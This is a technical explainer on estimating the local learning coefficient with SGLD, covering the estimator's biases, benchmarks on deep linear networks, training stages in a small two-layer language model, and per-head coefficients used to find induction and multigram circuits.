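Most mid-training checkpoints still have directions in which the loss decreases, and the sampler moves along them. If the sampled points have a lower average loss than the checkpoint, the estimate is negative, even though the true λ cannot be negative.

The quadratic calculation extends to this case. Suppose the loss has a slope $g$ along a direction with no curvature. The posterior then centres on a displacement of $-n\beta g/\gamma$, where the loss is lower by $n\beta g^2/\gamma$, and this reduces the estimate by

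$$\frac{(n\beta)^2g^2}{\gamma}.$$

With $n\beta=21.7$ and γ = 100, a slope of 1 lowers the estimate by 4.7. Raising γ shrinks this error, which explains why Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training only with sufficiently strong localization. But a higher γ also hides more of the gently curved directions, so reducing one error enlarges the other. Hoogland and colleagues set γ as low as possible without letting the chains escape to a better solution.

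Some evidence suggests that estimates away from minima are still meaningful. Lau and colleagues recovered the right coefficient at weights found by ordinary training, which may not have been exact minima. Chen and colleagues got sensible values throughout the training of their toy network. Hoogland and colleagues speculate that the procedure may in effect measure the λ of a different function, for which the current weights are at equilibrium, but leave the explanation as an open problem.

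Ji and colleagues avoid this difficulty by changing the loss. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the checkpoint's predictions and those of the altered model. This divergence is never negative and is zero at the checkpoint, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum. However, their estimate measures how tightly the weights are constrained by preserving the checkpoint's predictions, including the wrong ones, rather than by the training loss.

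### Step size and correlated draws

SGLD also makes errors of its own, because it takes steps of finite size and each draw starts from the previous one. Along a direction with curvature μ, one step multiplies the displacement from $w^*$ by $1-a$ before adding noise, where

$$a=\frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(n\beta\mu+\gamma).$$

If $a$ is small, the chain moves slowly. In Hoogland and colleagues' language-model settings, $a$ is 0.05 for a flat direction, so a displacement takes about 14 steps to decay by half. Two hundred successive draws therefore contain much less information than 200 independent ones. Because the chain starts at the checkpoint, keeping the early draws lowers the contribution of a gently curved direction by about 5%.

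A large $a$ pushes the estimate up. Once the chain has settled, its variance exceeds the correct value by a factor of $1/(1-a/2)$. In the worked example with $n\beta=1000$ and $\gamma=100$, a step size of 0.001 gives $a=0.55$ for the direction with curvature 1. This raises the direction's contribution from 0.455 to 0.63, above the true maximum of 1/2 for any direction. Above $a=2$, the displacement grows at every step and the chain diverges.

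No single step size suits every direction, so the experimenter has to find a compromise. Hoogland and colleagues ran a grid of settings at the end of training, then checked the chosen settings at earlier checkpoints, because settings that work on the finished model can make the chain diverge on an earlier one. They also plotted the running estimate along each chain. A curve that explodes points to too strong a gradient term, and one that is still climbing at the end points to too small a step. If the curve drops below zero, the chain has escaped to a region of lower loss than the checkpoint's.

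In the regression transformer, batch size made almost no difference to the estimate over the range Hoogland and colleagues tried, and neither did dataset size above a threshold. Single chains disagreed widely, but averaging them reduced the variation. Across repeated estimates with different random seeds, the standard deviation was 4.2 on values that reach well over 100. For the published curves, they reset the random seed at every checkpoint, so each one received the same batches and noise. This makes the curves smoother without changing their overall shape, so a smooth curve is not evidence that the estimates are precise.

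### Tests where the true value is known

Researchers can compare estimates with exact answers mainly in deep linear networks. These networks have no nonlinearities, so a single matrix can compute the same function, but their loss is highly degenerate. The smallest example, with two weights and a target of zero, has the loss $u^2v^2$. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the lowest λ among the optimal weights of a deep linear network of any size. For two layers of width 100 and a target matrix of rank 50, the formula gives 4,687.5, while half the number of weights is 10,000.

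Wang and colleagues cite Furman and Lau (2024) as evidence that the estimates are accurate in cases where the coefficient is known. Lau and colleagues had also tested SGLD on deep linear networks, but they generated the weights at random and compared the estimates with the lowest λ that any optimal weights could have. The true λ at the tested weights may be higher, so an accurate estimate could exceed the value they compared it with.

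*From Global to Local*, by Rohan Hitchcock and Jesse Hoogland, fixes this problem by constructing weights whose exact λ is known. One set consists of the most degenerate optimal weights, in networks of up to about 100 million parameters. Another consists of more typical, less degenerate optimal weights, but calculating their λ requires solving a series of integer optimization problems, which limited those networks to about 10,000 parameters.

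On the most degenerate weights, plain SGLD reached an average error near zero only at step sizes where a significant fraction of the runs diverged. Two adaptive versions of SGLD, which scale the step separately for each weight, stayed accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the one based on RMSProp, a standard optimizer that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. When its step size is too large, the failure is obvious because its estimates are far above the theoretical maximum.

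They also tried both methods on single attention heads in a four-layer language model without MLPs, where no exact answer exists. The RMSProp version produced consistent curves over training, and plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values with no sign of a problem. The published curves for the 3-million-parameter model came from plain SGLD, which is a reason for some caution, although Hoogland and colleagues tuned their settings and inspected the chains.

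The benchmark is also limited because deep linear networks have only some of the kinds of degeneracy that a transformer can have, and the tests begin at exact minima. The good results also lack a proof. The known guarantees for SGLD require that the gradient grow at most linearly with distance from some point. In a deep linear network with $N$ layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so its gradient grows too fast when there are two or more layers. The basic algorithm, without batches, provably diverges on such losses if it runs over the whole weight space. Short chains near a minimum evidently do better than the theory guarantees, and Hitchcock and Hoogland call the reason an open problem.

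### Whether the order is more reliable than the values

Wang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the estimates are accurate for transformers, but they believe that a head with a higher estimate than another also has a higher true coefficient. Most applications need only this ordering, since they compare heads or follow one network through training.

The quadratic formula shows that the estimates can rank components in the wrong order. With $n\beta=21.7$ and γ = 100, a component with a single direction of curvature 10 has a true coefficient of 0.5 and an estimate of 0.34, while a component with ten directions of curvature 0.1 has a true coefficient of 5 and an estimate of 0.11. The order reverses because the estimate misses most of the contribution from the shallow directions. Whether this happens between real attention heads depends on their curvatures. Two heads whose curvatures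 are spread in similar ways should be ranked correctly, and so should successive checkpoints of one head if its geometry changes gradually.

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested the order directly by counting how many pairs of networks had estimates in the same order as their true coefficients. The adaptive samplers again did better than plain SGLD over a wider range of step sizes. This partly supports Wang and colleagues' belief, but the networks within each size class differed in depth, width and target rank. Many pairs therefore had very different coefficients, which makes them easier to rank than two heads of the same shape in the same layer.

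Plain SGLD also underestimated λ at the most degenerate weights, though it was accurate at more typical ones. If the same bias holds in transformers, it would exaggerate a fall in λ during training without reversing the order of the checkpoints. The safest conclusion to draw from an LLC curve is therefore the direction of a large, sustained change, provided the settings stay the same throughout.

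### The cost of a curve

Estimating the LLC at one checkpoint takes about as much compute as a few hundred to a few thousand training steps. With 20 chains of 200 steps, Hoogland and colleagues used 4,000 steps per checkpoint, or 8% of the 50,000 steps in the training run. For 500 checkpoints, that is two million steps, forty times the length of training. They report about 200 hours on one A100 GPU for the two-layer model, which had taken about six hours to train, and about 125 hours for the one-layer model. For further training runs of the two-layer model they used fewer chains, which cut the time to about two hours per run on a TPU, Google's AI chip. The regression transformer took up to 72 CPU-hours per run.

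Memory is a smaller concern, because the sampler needs only one extra copy of the weights, to store the original checkpoint. Hoogland and colleagues expect the number of draws, between 100 and 10,000, not to depend on model size. If so, the compute for each estimate, relative to a training step, would stay constant as models grow. Spacing the checkpoints logarithmically would keep their number low even in a long run.

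## Stages of training in the learning coefficient of a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of the two-layer, 3-million-parameter transformer and used the curve to divide the run into five stages. They then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and attention heads that matched those stages. (They did the same for the regression transformer.)

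### From a curve to stage boundaries

A developmental stage is a period of training between two plateaus of the LLC curve. The idea is based on an analogy with Bayesian learning, where a model can settle near one solution for a while before moving to another. To find the plateaus, Hoogland's team fitted the LLC curve with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that draws a smooth curve through noisy points. They then calculated the slope of the smooth curve against the logarithm of the training step, because the LLC changes more slowly as training goes on. A plateau is a point where this slope is zero or nearly zero.

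The slope crosses zero at a peak or a trough, so the boundary is easy to place. If the curve flattens and then continues in the same direction, the slope may never quite reach zero, so the procedure counts a slope as flat when its absolute value is below a tolerance. The absolute slope must also be at a local minimum, since otherwise several neighbouring checkpoints would count as boundaries.

The language model has boundaries at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000. The one at 6,500 is a peak and the one at 8,500 is a trough. The LLC rose both before and after step 900, and on balance both before and after step 17,000, so these two boundaries are probably pauses that depend on the tolerance. The time axis matters for pauses as well. By the chain rule,

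$$\frac{d\hat\lambda}{d\log t}=t\,\frac{d\hat\lambda}{dt},$$

so the two slopes are zero at exactly the same steps, but they are not close to zero to the same degree. With a fixed tolerance on the logarithmic slope, the curve has to be 19 times flatter per step at step 17,000 than at step 900 to count as a plateau.

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the result is sensitive to four choices: the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the time axis and the tolerance. Once these are fixed, a program can find the boundaries without further human judgement. They do not report how far the boundaries move under other choices. The learning rate was constant throughout the run, so the plateaus cannot be artefacts of a learning-rate schedule.

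| Stage | Steps | Change in loss (nats) | Change in LLC | Main change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common n-grams, use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads, in-context learning |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None |

### LM1: bigrams

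In the first 900 steps, or about 92 million tokens, the model learns which tokens tend to follow which. The evidence is the bigram score, which Hoogland and colleagues averaged over 5,000 fixed positions in the text. The score reaches its minimum near the boundary with LM2, at 0.3 nats above the entropy of the bigram frequencies. No model can score below that entropy, and a model that looked only at the current token could do no better than reproduce the frequencies exactly. More than half of the run's total fall in loss happens during this stage.

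The minimum in the score is useful evidence of when the model starts to use earlier tokens. After that, its predictions have to move away from the bigram frequencies, so the score gets worse again even as the loss keeps falling.

The team also compared the model's predictions before and after each stage and highlighted the tokens whose logits had changed most. In LM1, the model improved on words that the small vocabulary splits in two, such as "ab" followed by "out" and "mot" followed by "ion".

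### LM2: n-grams and position

The model has a learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions, which the attention heads use to locate tokens in the text. Hoogland and colleagues set all these vectors to zero during evaluation and measured the loss at thirteen positions, from the first to the thousandth. This made a negligible difference at every position throughout LM1. The loss without position vectors diverged from the normal loss from the start of LM2, so the model had begun to rely on them.

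By step 6,400 the vectors had also come to lie roughly along a line, possibly a curved one, in the 256-dimensional space. A single direction accounted for 94.2% of their variance, compared with about 61% for a random walk. This arrangement would make it easier for one head to attend to several recent tokens, which it must do to store n-grams by itself.

Performance on common n-grams improved at the same time. To choose the n-grams, the team split each of the 50,257 entries in GPT-2's vocabulary into the small model's tokens and kept the first 1,000 of each length $n$. GPT-2's vocabulary was built by repeatedly merging the most frequent pairs of tokens, so the entries near the top are common strings. The n-gram score divides the loss on ordinary text by the loss on these n-grams, so a general improvement in using context does not raise it. For $n=3$ and $n=4$, the score rose sharply during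 LM2. In the sample texts, some of the biggest improvements were on words such as "Linux", "Python", "Supreme" and "database", which the tokenizer splits into three or four pieces.

The future heads of the induction circuit began to compose near the start of LM2, several thousand steps before prefix matching rose. At first this composition was not selective. In later stages, the induction heads (1:6 and 1:7) kept high composition scores with the previous-token heads (0:1 and 0:4), while their scores with other first-layer heads dropped. Some first-layer heads also attended slightly more to the previous token during LM2.

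### LM3 and LM4: the induction circuit

The previous-token matching scores of heads 0:1 and 0:4 rise over both LM3 and LM4. The prefix-matching scores of heads 1:6 and 1:7 rise during LM4, which completes the circuit, and the in-context learning score drops. In the sample texts, the model gets better at predicting "Dursley" after the name has appeared once, as Olsson and colleagues also saw in their models. LM4 runs from about 0.9 to 1.7 billion training tokens. The equivalent change came later in Olsson and colleagues' models, but they used a different vocabulary and training settings, so the gap has no obvious single cause.

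Both the LLC and the loss fall during LM3. Taken at face value, the drop in the LLC means that the model becomes more degenerate, or simpler in the sense of the LLC, just as part of a new circuit appears. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that this may be related to interaction between heads, but they did not investigate it.

The fall of 1.57 is small enough that it could be estimation error, since repeated estimates for the regression transformer varied by more than that. The paper doesn't report how much repeated estimates vary for the language model, but resetting the sampler's random seed at every checkpoint cancels some of the error when two checkpoints are compared. The same sequence of stages also appears in other training runs, which is better evidence that the fall is real.

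Repeated runs would not reveal a bias that affects every run in the same way. One possible bias of this kind is that the estimate comes out too low at checkpoints where the loss still slopes. This bias is about 4.7 times the squared slope, so a rise of only 0.33 in the squared slope would account for the entire fall in LM3. Nobody has reported whether the slope rose then. The fall in the estimate is therefore well supported, but it is less certain that the true coefficient fell too.

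### LM5: no change found

The last stage, LM5, takes up two thirds of the run, and Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in it. The loss still fell by 0.34 nats, nearly as much as in LM4, so the model must have learned something. Either the improvement was spread over many small skills or it involved skills that none of the chosen scores measure. The LLC curve suggests that LM5 may contain further stages, but the estimates are noisy late in training, and the researchers drew no conclusions from them.

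### What the LLC adds to the loss

The boundaries between stages are not clearly visible in the language model's loss curve, whereas two of the regression transformer's four boundaries are clearly visible in its loss curve. Dividing the published total for each stage by the number of times the training step doubled during that stage shows how little the loss alone would reveal. This comparison excludes LM1 because it starts at step 0, which makes its number of doublings undefined.

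| Stage | Loss change per doubling | LLC change per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| LM2 | −0.43 | +7.9 |
| LM3 | −0.47 | −4.1 |
| LM4 | −0.40 | +8.6 |
| LM5 | −0.22 | +1.1 |

From step 900 to step 17,000, the loss falls at almost the same average rate in every stage, while the LLC rises, falls and rises again. These averages smooth over a noticeable bump in the loss after the LLC falls in LM3. Someone looking only at the loss could notice this bump, as Olsson and colleagues did in their models, but would have no comparable reason to put stage boundaries at step 900 or step 6,500.

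However, the two curves are not independent, because the LLC estimate is $n\beta$ (here 21.7) times the sampled models' average loss minus the checkpoint's loss. If the sampled models were so damaged that their average loss was the same at every checkpoint, the estimate would rise whenever the checkpoint's loss fell, and the LLC curve would be the loss curve upside down.

LM4 comes close to this. Dividing its LLC rise of 8.62 by 21.7 shows that the gap widened by 0.40 nats, the same amount by which the checkpoint's loss fell. The average loss of the sampled models therefore stayed about the same, and the sampler's noise removed the entire gain from induction. This calculation uses the reported test loss in place of the loss on the sampler's data, which should be nearly the same. In LM2, the checkpoint's loss fell by 1.22 nats, while the average loss of the sampled models fell by only about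 0.18.

In LM3, by contrast, the sampled models improved by about 0.25 nats, more than the checkpoint's 0.18. So although LM3 has the smallest LLC change in the first table, it is the clearest case of the LLC curve containing information that the loss curve does not. The LLC rises in LM2 and LM4 do show that small changes to the weights destroy the new skills, but the timing of those rises depends a lot on the loss.

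Measuring the LLC requires no prior knowledge of the circuit, but a plateau only marks when a stage begins or ends and doesn't identify what changed in the network. If one part of the network became more degenerate while another became less so, the two effects could offset each other in the total LLC. The evidence linking LM4 to induction comes only from the attention scores.

### Other seeds and a one-layer model

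The team repeated the two-layer run with five random seeds, which changed the initial weights and the order of the training batches. Stages LM1 to LM4 appeared in the LLC curve every time. In three of the five runs, LM5 split into two further stages, so the late part of the curve is less reproducible.

This is good evidence that the shape of the curve isn't an accident of one run. It is weaker evidence that the stages match the skills, because Hoogland and colleagues present only the loss and the LLC for the additional runs. They do not show, for example, that prefix matching starts to rise at the LM3–LM4 boundary in each of the five runs.

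The one-layer model provides a partial test of the match. At step 900 its bigram score reached a minimum, the position vectors began to matter and the n-gram scores started to improve suddenly. All three changes happened at a single stage boundary, and at the same checkpoint as in the two-layer model. Similar timing early in training is plausible because bigrams need no attention and the two models had the same vocabulary and kind of training data. Most of the analysis used one checkpoint every 100 steps, so the agreement is only precise to within 100 steps.

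In the one-layer model, though, step 900 was the second boundary, because the LLC had already peaked at around step 400 and then fallen until step 900. The two-layer model's LLC did not do this. The team did not investigate why, but they note a resemblance to LM3, where a bump in the loss also followed the fall. A one-layer model of this kind cannot form an induction circuit, so a falling LLC does not by itself indicate that one is forming. The two falls may have different causes.

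### How strong the match is

The stage boundaries came from the LLC, but Hoogland and colleagues chose which scores to compare with them. They say they searched for changes that coincided with the stages, to check that the division was meaningful. They already knew from Olsson and colleagues what a two-layer model without MLPs ends up learning, and they don't report how many other scores they tried. A failed search also doesn't count against the method as they use it, because they found no matching change for LM5 and still treat it as a stage.

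A researcher would also have expected this order of skills without the LLC, since it follows the number of attention layers that each skill requires. The team cite Edelman and colleagues (2024), who found a comparable progression on synthetic sequences. The test of the LLC is therefore whether it gives the right timing.

The evidence for these boundaries varies considerably in strength. The boundary at step 900 has the best support, because three separate measures change together there and the same happens in a second model. At step 8,500, the prefix-matching scores begin to rise and the in-context learning score begins to drop. The boundary at step 6,500 is less convincing, because previous-token attention had already increased somewhat during LM2 and continued to rise through LM4. The boundary at step 17,000 marks the end of one change, but the team could not identify another that starts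 there. They write that the stages "roughly coincided" with significant changes, which seems fair.

A stricter test would fix the scores and the smoothing in advance, run the analysis on new seeds, and count how often randomly placed boundaries match the scores equally well. The paper includes no such comparison. The before-and-after comparison of individual tokens is a partial substitute because it doesn't depend on a score designed for a known skill, but someone still has to choose the texts and interpret the highlighted tokens.

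Even if the LLC changed exactly when circuits formed, that would not show which caused the other. Learning a skill changes the weights and therefore the loss around them, so the LLC could change because a new circuit formed. Degeneracy could also influence which circuit forms, or both could follow from something else, such as the order in which the data makes skills worth learning. Hoogland and colleagues leave causation to future work, and the abstract of the journal version describes the result as "suggestive evidence" of a link.

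They also describe the language model and the regression transformer as two case studies, and do not claim that other architectures, datasets or training settings would produce the same stages. They expect plateaus to separate only large changes within a network, such as the arrival of in-context learning. Smaller changes can happen without leaving a boundary, and the multigram heads can't be distinguished separately in the curve.

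## How individual attention heads develop

A plateau in the whole network's LLC marks a stage boundary but does not show which component changed. Wang and colleagues narrowed the measurement by varying the weights of only one attention head at a time and by measuring the loss on different kinds of data. They followed all sixteen heads of the 3-million-parameter model through training. Heads with different functions had differently shaped LLC curves, and the researchers used some of these curves to find a previously undescribed circuit.

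### Freezing weights and changing the data

The weight-refined LLC is the LLC of a model in which only one component's weights may vary. For a checkpoint $w^*$, let $v^*$ be the weights of that component, such as one attention head, and $u^*$ all the other weights, which stay frozen. The data-refined LLC is the LLC when the loss, written $\ell'$, comes from a chosen data distribution $q'$ instead of the training distribution. With both changes at once, the volume of low-loss weights is

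$$V(\varepsilon)=\operatorname{vol}\{\,v\in B:\ \ell'(u^*,v)\le \ell'(u^*,v^*)+\varepsilon\,\},$$

where $B$ is a small ball around $v^*$, and the coefficient is

$$\lambda(w^*;v,q')=-\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\,\log_2\frac{V(\varepsilon/2)}{V(\varepsilon)}.$$

If $q'$ is the training distribution, only the weight refinement remains, and if $v$ includes every weight, only the data refinement does.

The estimator changes accordingly. The localized posterior now covers the head's weights alone:

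$$p(v\mid w^*)\;\propto\;\exp\left\{-n\beta\,\ell'_n(u^*,v)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert v-v^*\rVert^2\right\}.$$

SGLD computes its usual step but applies only the part that moves the chosen head. Both the steps and the average loss use batches from the chosen data. The estimate is still $n\beta$ times the average rise in loss above the checkpoint's loss.

The definition requires that no nearby $v$ has a lower loss than $v^*$. This condition still holds when some weights are frozen, because a minimum over all the weights is also a minimum over any subset of them. It usually fails when the data changes, since training on the Pile does not bring the weights to a minimum for computer code. The remaining slope in the loss lowers the estimate, as it does at any checkpoint that is not a minimum. A low data-refined estimate can therefore mean that the head's weights are loosely constrained on that data,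 or that adjusting them could still reduce the loss on it.

The heads' coefficients also do not add up to the whole model's. At the end of training, single heads have estimates of very roughly 20 to 50, so the sixteen total more than 300, but the plotted estimates for whole networks stay below 200. Redundancy between heads could cause this. Another possible cause is that once noise in several heads has ruined the predictions, noise in the others can't make them much worse.

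### Curves that start together and separate

Early in training, the weight-refined LLC curves of the heads look alike. They gradually diverge, but heads of the same type keep curves of similar height and shape, with turning points at similar times. Wang and colleagues tested this with clustering algorithms, which sort items into a chosen number of groups by similarity. The input for each head was its curve on the Pile followed by its curve on GitHub code, with no information about what the head does. They compared the resulting groups with labels based on attention scores and ablation. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), a later study of the same network, uses the same labels for the previous-token, current-token and induction heads.

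In layer 1, standard K-means with two groups separated the induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, from the six multigram heads. Two of the three other algorithms gave the same result. The third, which allows for differences in timing, grouped the bracket heads 1:3 and 1:5 with the induction heads. With four groups, three of the four algorithms split the multigram heads into pairs, one of which was 1:3 and 1:5.

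The results for layer 0 were less clear. K-means with three groups separated the current-token head, the two previous-token heads and the five multigram heads exactly. But two other algorithms grouped the current-token head with the previous-token heads and split the multigram heads. Wang and colleagues chose the number of groups by eye because they did not trust the standard quality scores with only eight curves per layer. In layer 0, one such score was better for two groups than for three. So the match with the head types on this one run depends partly on choices the researchers made after seeing the curves.

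Their test on other seeds is more convincing. They trained three more models and assigned each new head to the groups already fitted to the original model, using the version of K-means that compares curves by shape. The table gives the results with two groups in layer 1 and three in layer 0.

| Run | Induction heads: actual / assigned | Previous-token heads: actual / assigned | Current-token head: actual / assigned |
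|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2 | 1:0 / 1:0 | 0:1 / 0:1 | 0:6 / 0:4, 0:6 |
| Seed 3 | 1:6 / 1:6 | 0:4 / 0:4 | 0:2 / 0:2, 0:3, 0:5, 0:6, 0:7 |
| Seed 4 | 1:1, 1:3 / 1:1, 1:3 | 0:0, 0:3 / 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 / 0:6 |

The curves identified every induction head and every previous-token head with no false positives, even though the number of these heads differed between runs. Picking the right number of heads at random would find all the induction heads with a probability of 1 in 1,792. But the procedure isolated the current-token head in only one of the three runs.

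In some of the runs with extra seeds, the whole-model LLC never fell, so there was no LM3 stage. Hoogland and colleagues had seen LM1 to LM4 in all five of their repeated runs. The two teams used different sampler settings, which may explain the disagreement. The multigram heads' own coefficients started to fall after LM2 in every run, so in this respect the single-head curves were more reproducible than the whole-model curve.

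### Coefficients and memorised phrases

Among the layer 1 heads, those with a higher final coefficient have memorised more multigrams. For each head, Wang and colleagues took the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most when the head was ablated, and counted the distinct bracket pairs, skip n-grams and n-grams among them. Across the multigram heads, the squared correlation between this count and the final coefficient was 0.81 in layer 1 and 0.78 in layer 0. The induction and bracket heads have coefficients at the low end of the layer 1 range. This fits the interpretation of the coefficient λ as a measure of complexity, since a short rule describes induction or bracket matching, while a head that stores many separate phrases needs more of its weights to be set precisely.

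The correlations rest on only six multigram heads in layer 1 and five in layer 0. The count is also a rough proxy for memory. It includes only distinct n-grams that appear at least twice among the 1,000 worst-affected tokens, so a head that stored thousands of rare phrases could get a low score. In the podcast episode *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland, a co-author, told Filan about some supporting evidence from other work, which was unpublished at the time. In small models that had to memorise several versions of an artificial task called sparse parity, the coefficient rose with the number of versions.

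If a higher coefficient means more memorised phrases, its fall after LM2 suggests that the multigram heads lose some of them. Wang and colleagues think the fall is consistent with forgetting, but they are wary of that word because its precise meaning is unclear. They needed a measurement specific to simple multigrams before they could claim that the heads lose any of these phrases.

### Two induction heads on code

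Wang and colleagues used the data refinement to test predictions about what each head does. Code repeats variable names and syntax, which suits induction, and contains fewer of the English phrases that multigram heads store. The researchers therefore expected layer 1's induction heads to have higher coefficients on GitHub code than on the Pile, and its multigram heads to have lower ones, and both predictions were correct.

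The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, end training with almost the same coefficient on the Pile, but on code 1:6 has a clearly higher one. Wang and colleagues inferred that 1:6 specialises in repetitions that are common in code and tested the idea by ablation. The tokens whose predictions worsened most without 1:6 tended to involve punctuation and special characters, while those most affected by removing 1:7 came more from ordinary prose. The LLC had shown that the heads differ on code, but the examples were needed to show that the difference concerns syntax. Because these are selected cases that the researchers interpreted themselves, they support a tendency rather than a strict split between the heads.

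The heads also develop at different times. On code, the coefficient of 1:7 bends and peaks several thousand steps before the coefficient of 1:6. To check the timing, Wang and colleagues ablated each induction head in turn at every checkpoint and computed the in-context learning score, which then mostly reflects the remaining head. With 1:7 ablated, the score dropped at about the time the code coefficient of 1:6 peaked. With 1:6 ablated, it dropped at about the time the code coefficient of 1:7 peaked. So in this run, induction arrived in LM4 as two heads forming one after the other, though it looks like one event in the whole-model curve.

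Changing the data without singling out a head revealed less. Wang and colleagues measured the whole model's learning coefficient on children's stories, Wikipedia, scientific abstracts, French and Spanish, and most of the curves were close to vertically shifted copies of the original. The coefficient was highest on mathematics abstracts, followed by computer science, physics and economics. But on some datasets the fall in LM3 flattened out, and on others it came earlier, between steps 5,500 and 8,000. Wang and colleagues attribute these differences to their slightly higher $n\beta$ rather than to the data. If they are right, the boundaries of LM3 depend noticeably on this sampler setting.

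### The multigram circuit

The circuit that Wang and colleagues discovered links multigram heads in the two layers. They began their search by guessing that the layers would start cooperating on longer multigrams around LM3, because the two-layer model behaves much like a one-layer model until then. They thought this cooperation might also displace the simple multigrams that heads had stored on their own.

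To measure the simple multigrams separately, they used a trained one-layer model as the source of the data. Such a model has only patterns that single heads can store. At each position, the new loss compares its whole prediction with that of the two-layer model:

$$\ell'_n(w)=\frac{1}{n(K-1)}\sum_{i,k}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(M(t^i_{\le k})\,\big\|\,f_w(t^i_{\le k})\right),$$

where $M$ and $f_w$ are the predictions of the one-layer and two-layer models after the first $k$ tokens of text $i$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. (The paper prints a minus sign in front of the sum, presumably by mistake, since it would reward disagreement between the models.)

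Under this loss, the heads' coefficients matched their ordinary ones early on and diverged around LM3. During LM3 the coefficients of the layer 0 multigram heads began to fall, while those of the layer 1 multigram heads kept rising. In LM5 the layer 1 multigram heads' coefficients fell too, but much less. The coefficients of the previous-token, current-token and induction heads fell about as far as those of the layer 0 multigram heads, because heads of these three types stop handling simple multigrams when they take on their final roles. That explanation doesn't fit the layer 0 multigram heads, since ablation suggests that they predict multigrams throughout training. Wang and colleagues concluded that these heads were losing simple multigrams to make room for something else.

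That conclusion is shaky if it rests on the coefficients alone. As the two-layer model develops skills that the one-layer model lacks, it moves away from the weights that would best imitate the one-layer model. The new loss therefore slopes at the checkpoint, which lowers the estimate even if the head has lost nothing. Nobody has reported the slopes, but this bias could explain a general fall in the estimates. It would have to be stronger in layer 0 to produce the difference between the layers.

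Ablation gave more direct evidence. At step 8,500, removing head 0:7 mainly hurt the completion of words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". By step 50,000, none of these was among the most affected tokens, and removing the head hurt the prediction of closing brackets and quotation marks, much as removing head 1:5 did. Head 0:7 spread its attention more widely than head 1:5, which attended mainly to the opening bracket.

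Some phrases seemed to move between layers. At step 8,500, head 0:0 was responsible for "ago" in phrases such as "years ago", but by the end of training head 1:0 was. Head 0:0 was still responsible for the "ago" at the end of "Santiago". There are only a handful of these examples, and a head can still be responsible for a phrase that has dropped out of its 1,000 most affected tokens.

Path patching from the layer 0 multigram heads into head 1:5 showed when 1:5 began to use their output. On nested brackets, the patching began to raise the loss around the time Wang and colleagues expected the heads to change roles. On unnested brackets, it raised the loss somewhat during LM4 but made little difference by the end of training, so 1:5 seems to have used layer 0 for a while even for simple brackets.

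Composition scores fit the same timing. Scores between the layer 0 and layer 1 multigram heads fell in LM2 and rose in LM4, and each layer 0 multigram head's scores with the different layer 1 multigram heads moved together. The layer 0 multigram heads' scores with the induction heads fell during LM4. Their plotted scores are modest in absolute terms, staying below about 0.1, while those for the previous-token heads reach around 0.15.

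The path patching is the strongest evidence in this chain because it intervenes on the route from layer 0 to head 1:5. It shows that this route matters for nested brackets in one trained model. Wang and colleagues altered all the layer 0 multigram heads at once, so the result does not isolate the contribution of 0:7. They reported no patching into other layer 1 heads or in the extra seeds. Hoogland told Filan that the circuit appears "every bit as fundamental as the induction circuit", which goes well beyond this evidence. He described the LLC's role more modestly, saying that a sign that information may be moving between layers "can set you off", but that ablations and composition scores then have to confirm it.

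### What the Hessian and ablation measures found

Wang and colleagues also tested whether simpler measures would give the same results by estimating the trace of the Hessian for the whole model and for single heads. The whole-model trace showed the boundaries between LM1 and LM2 and between LM3 and LM4, but not the one between LM2 and LM3. It also kept rising after LM4, when the LLC had largely levelled off. For single heads, the trace separated the layer 0 types fairly well. In layer 1 it was ambiguous, because 1:6 could be mistaken for a multigram head and noise made it hard to tell which peaks were real. The traces measured on code were too noisy to interpret.

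The trace of the Fisher information told much the same story with more noise, and the team measured it only for the whole model. (Ji and colleagues later found in the larger Pythia-1B that this trace follows the model-wide course of causal effects rather than a component's own role.)

In theory, the Hessian's rank is the Hessian statistic closest to λ, but the attempt to estimate it failed. One version counted about 8,300 eigenvalues above a threshold of 500. These would add up to more than four million, while the plotted traces for the whole model are on the order of 100,000 or less. The count must be wrong unless enormous negative eigenvalues cancel the difference. Wang and colleagues call the rank results inconclusive, so we can't tell from them whether a well-measured rank could match the LLC.

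Ablation did better. At points throughout training, the researchers replaced each head's output with zeros, with its average output, and with its output on a different text. The resulting curves distinguished the previous-token heads, the current-token head and 1:7, though 1:6 stood out less clearly than in the LLC curves. They also showed that 0:0 was unusual for much of training. At step 8,500, this head spread its attention over all the single spaces in the preceding text, which its LLC curve revealed less clearly. The LLC was better at showing that 0:0 ends up as an ordinary multigram head. Ablation also generally takes less compute.

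At the end of training, ranking the heads by the effect of replacing their outputs with those from another text gave nearly the same order as ranking them by LLC, and the Hessian trace gave a similar order. Wang and colleagues consider this agreement meaningful because the trace uses second derivatives at one point, while the LLC uses the loss at many. But some agreement between the trace and the LLC was expected, because at their settings the LLC estimate weights gently curved directions roughly in proportion to their curvature, as a trace does.

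Estimating a head's LLC can disrupt the model much more than ablating the head does. Wang and colleagues describe the LLC as a kind of ablation that applies typical random changes to the weights instead of removing an output. With $n\beta=30$, an estimate of 30 for a head means that these changes raise the loss by 1 nat on average. Replacing a layer 1 head's output with its average raises the loss by at most about 0.2 nats. The random changes do more damage, probably because a scrambled head writes misleading vectors into the residual stream. A head's coefficient therefore depends partly on how badly the head can disrupt the rest of the network, as well as on how much it has learned.

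### Why final values were not enough

Wang and colleagues argue that many of their results depended on following the heads through training. In the published paper, they say they could not have clustered the heads by the weight-refined LLC without seeing how it changed during training. In their earlier preprint, they said only that they could not have done so "confidently".

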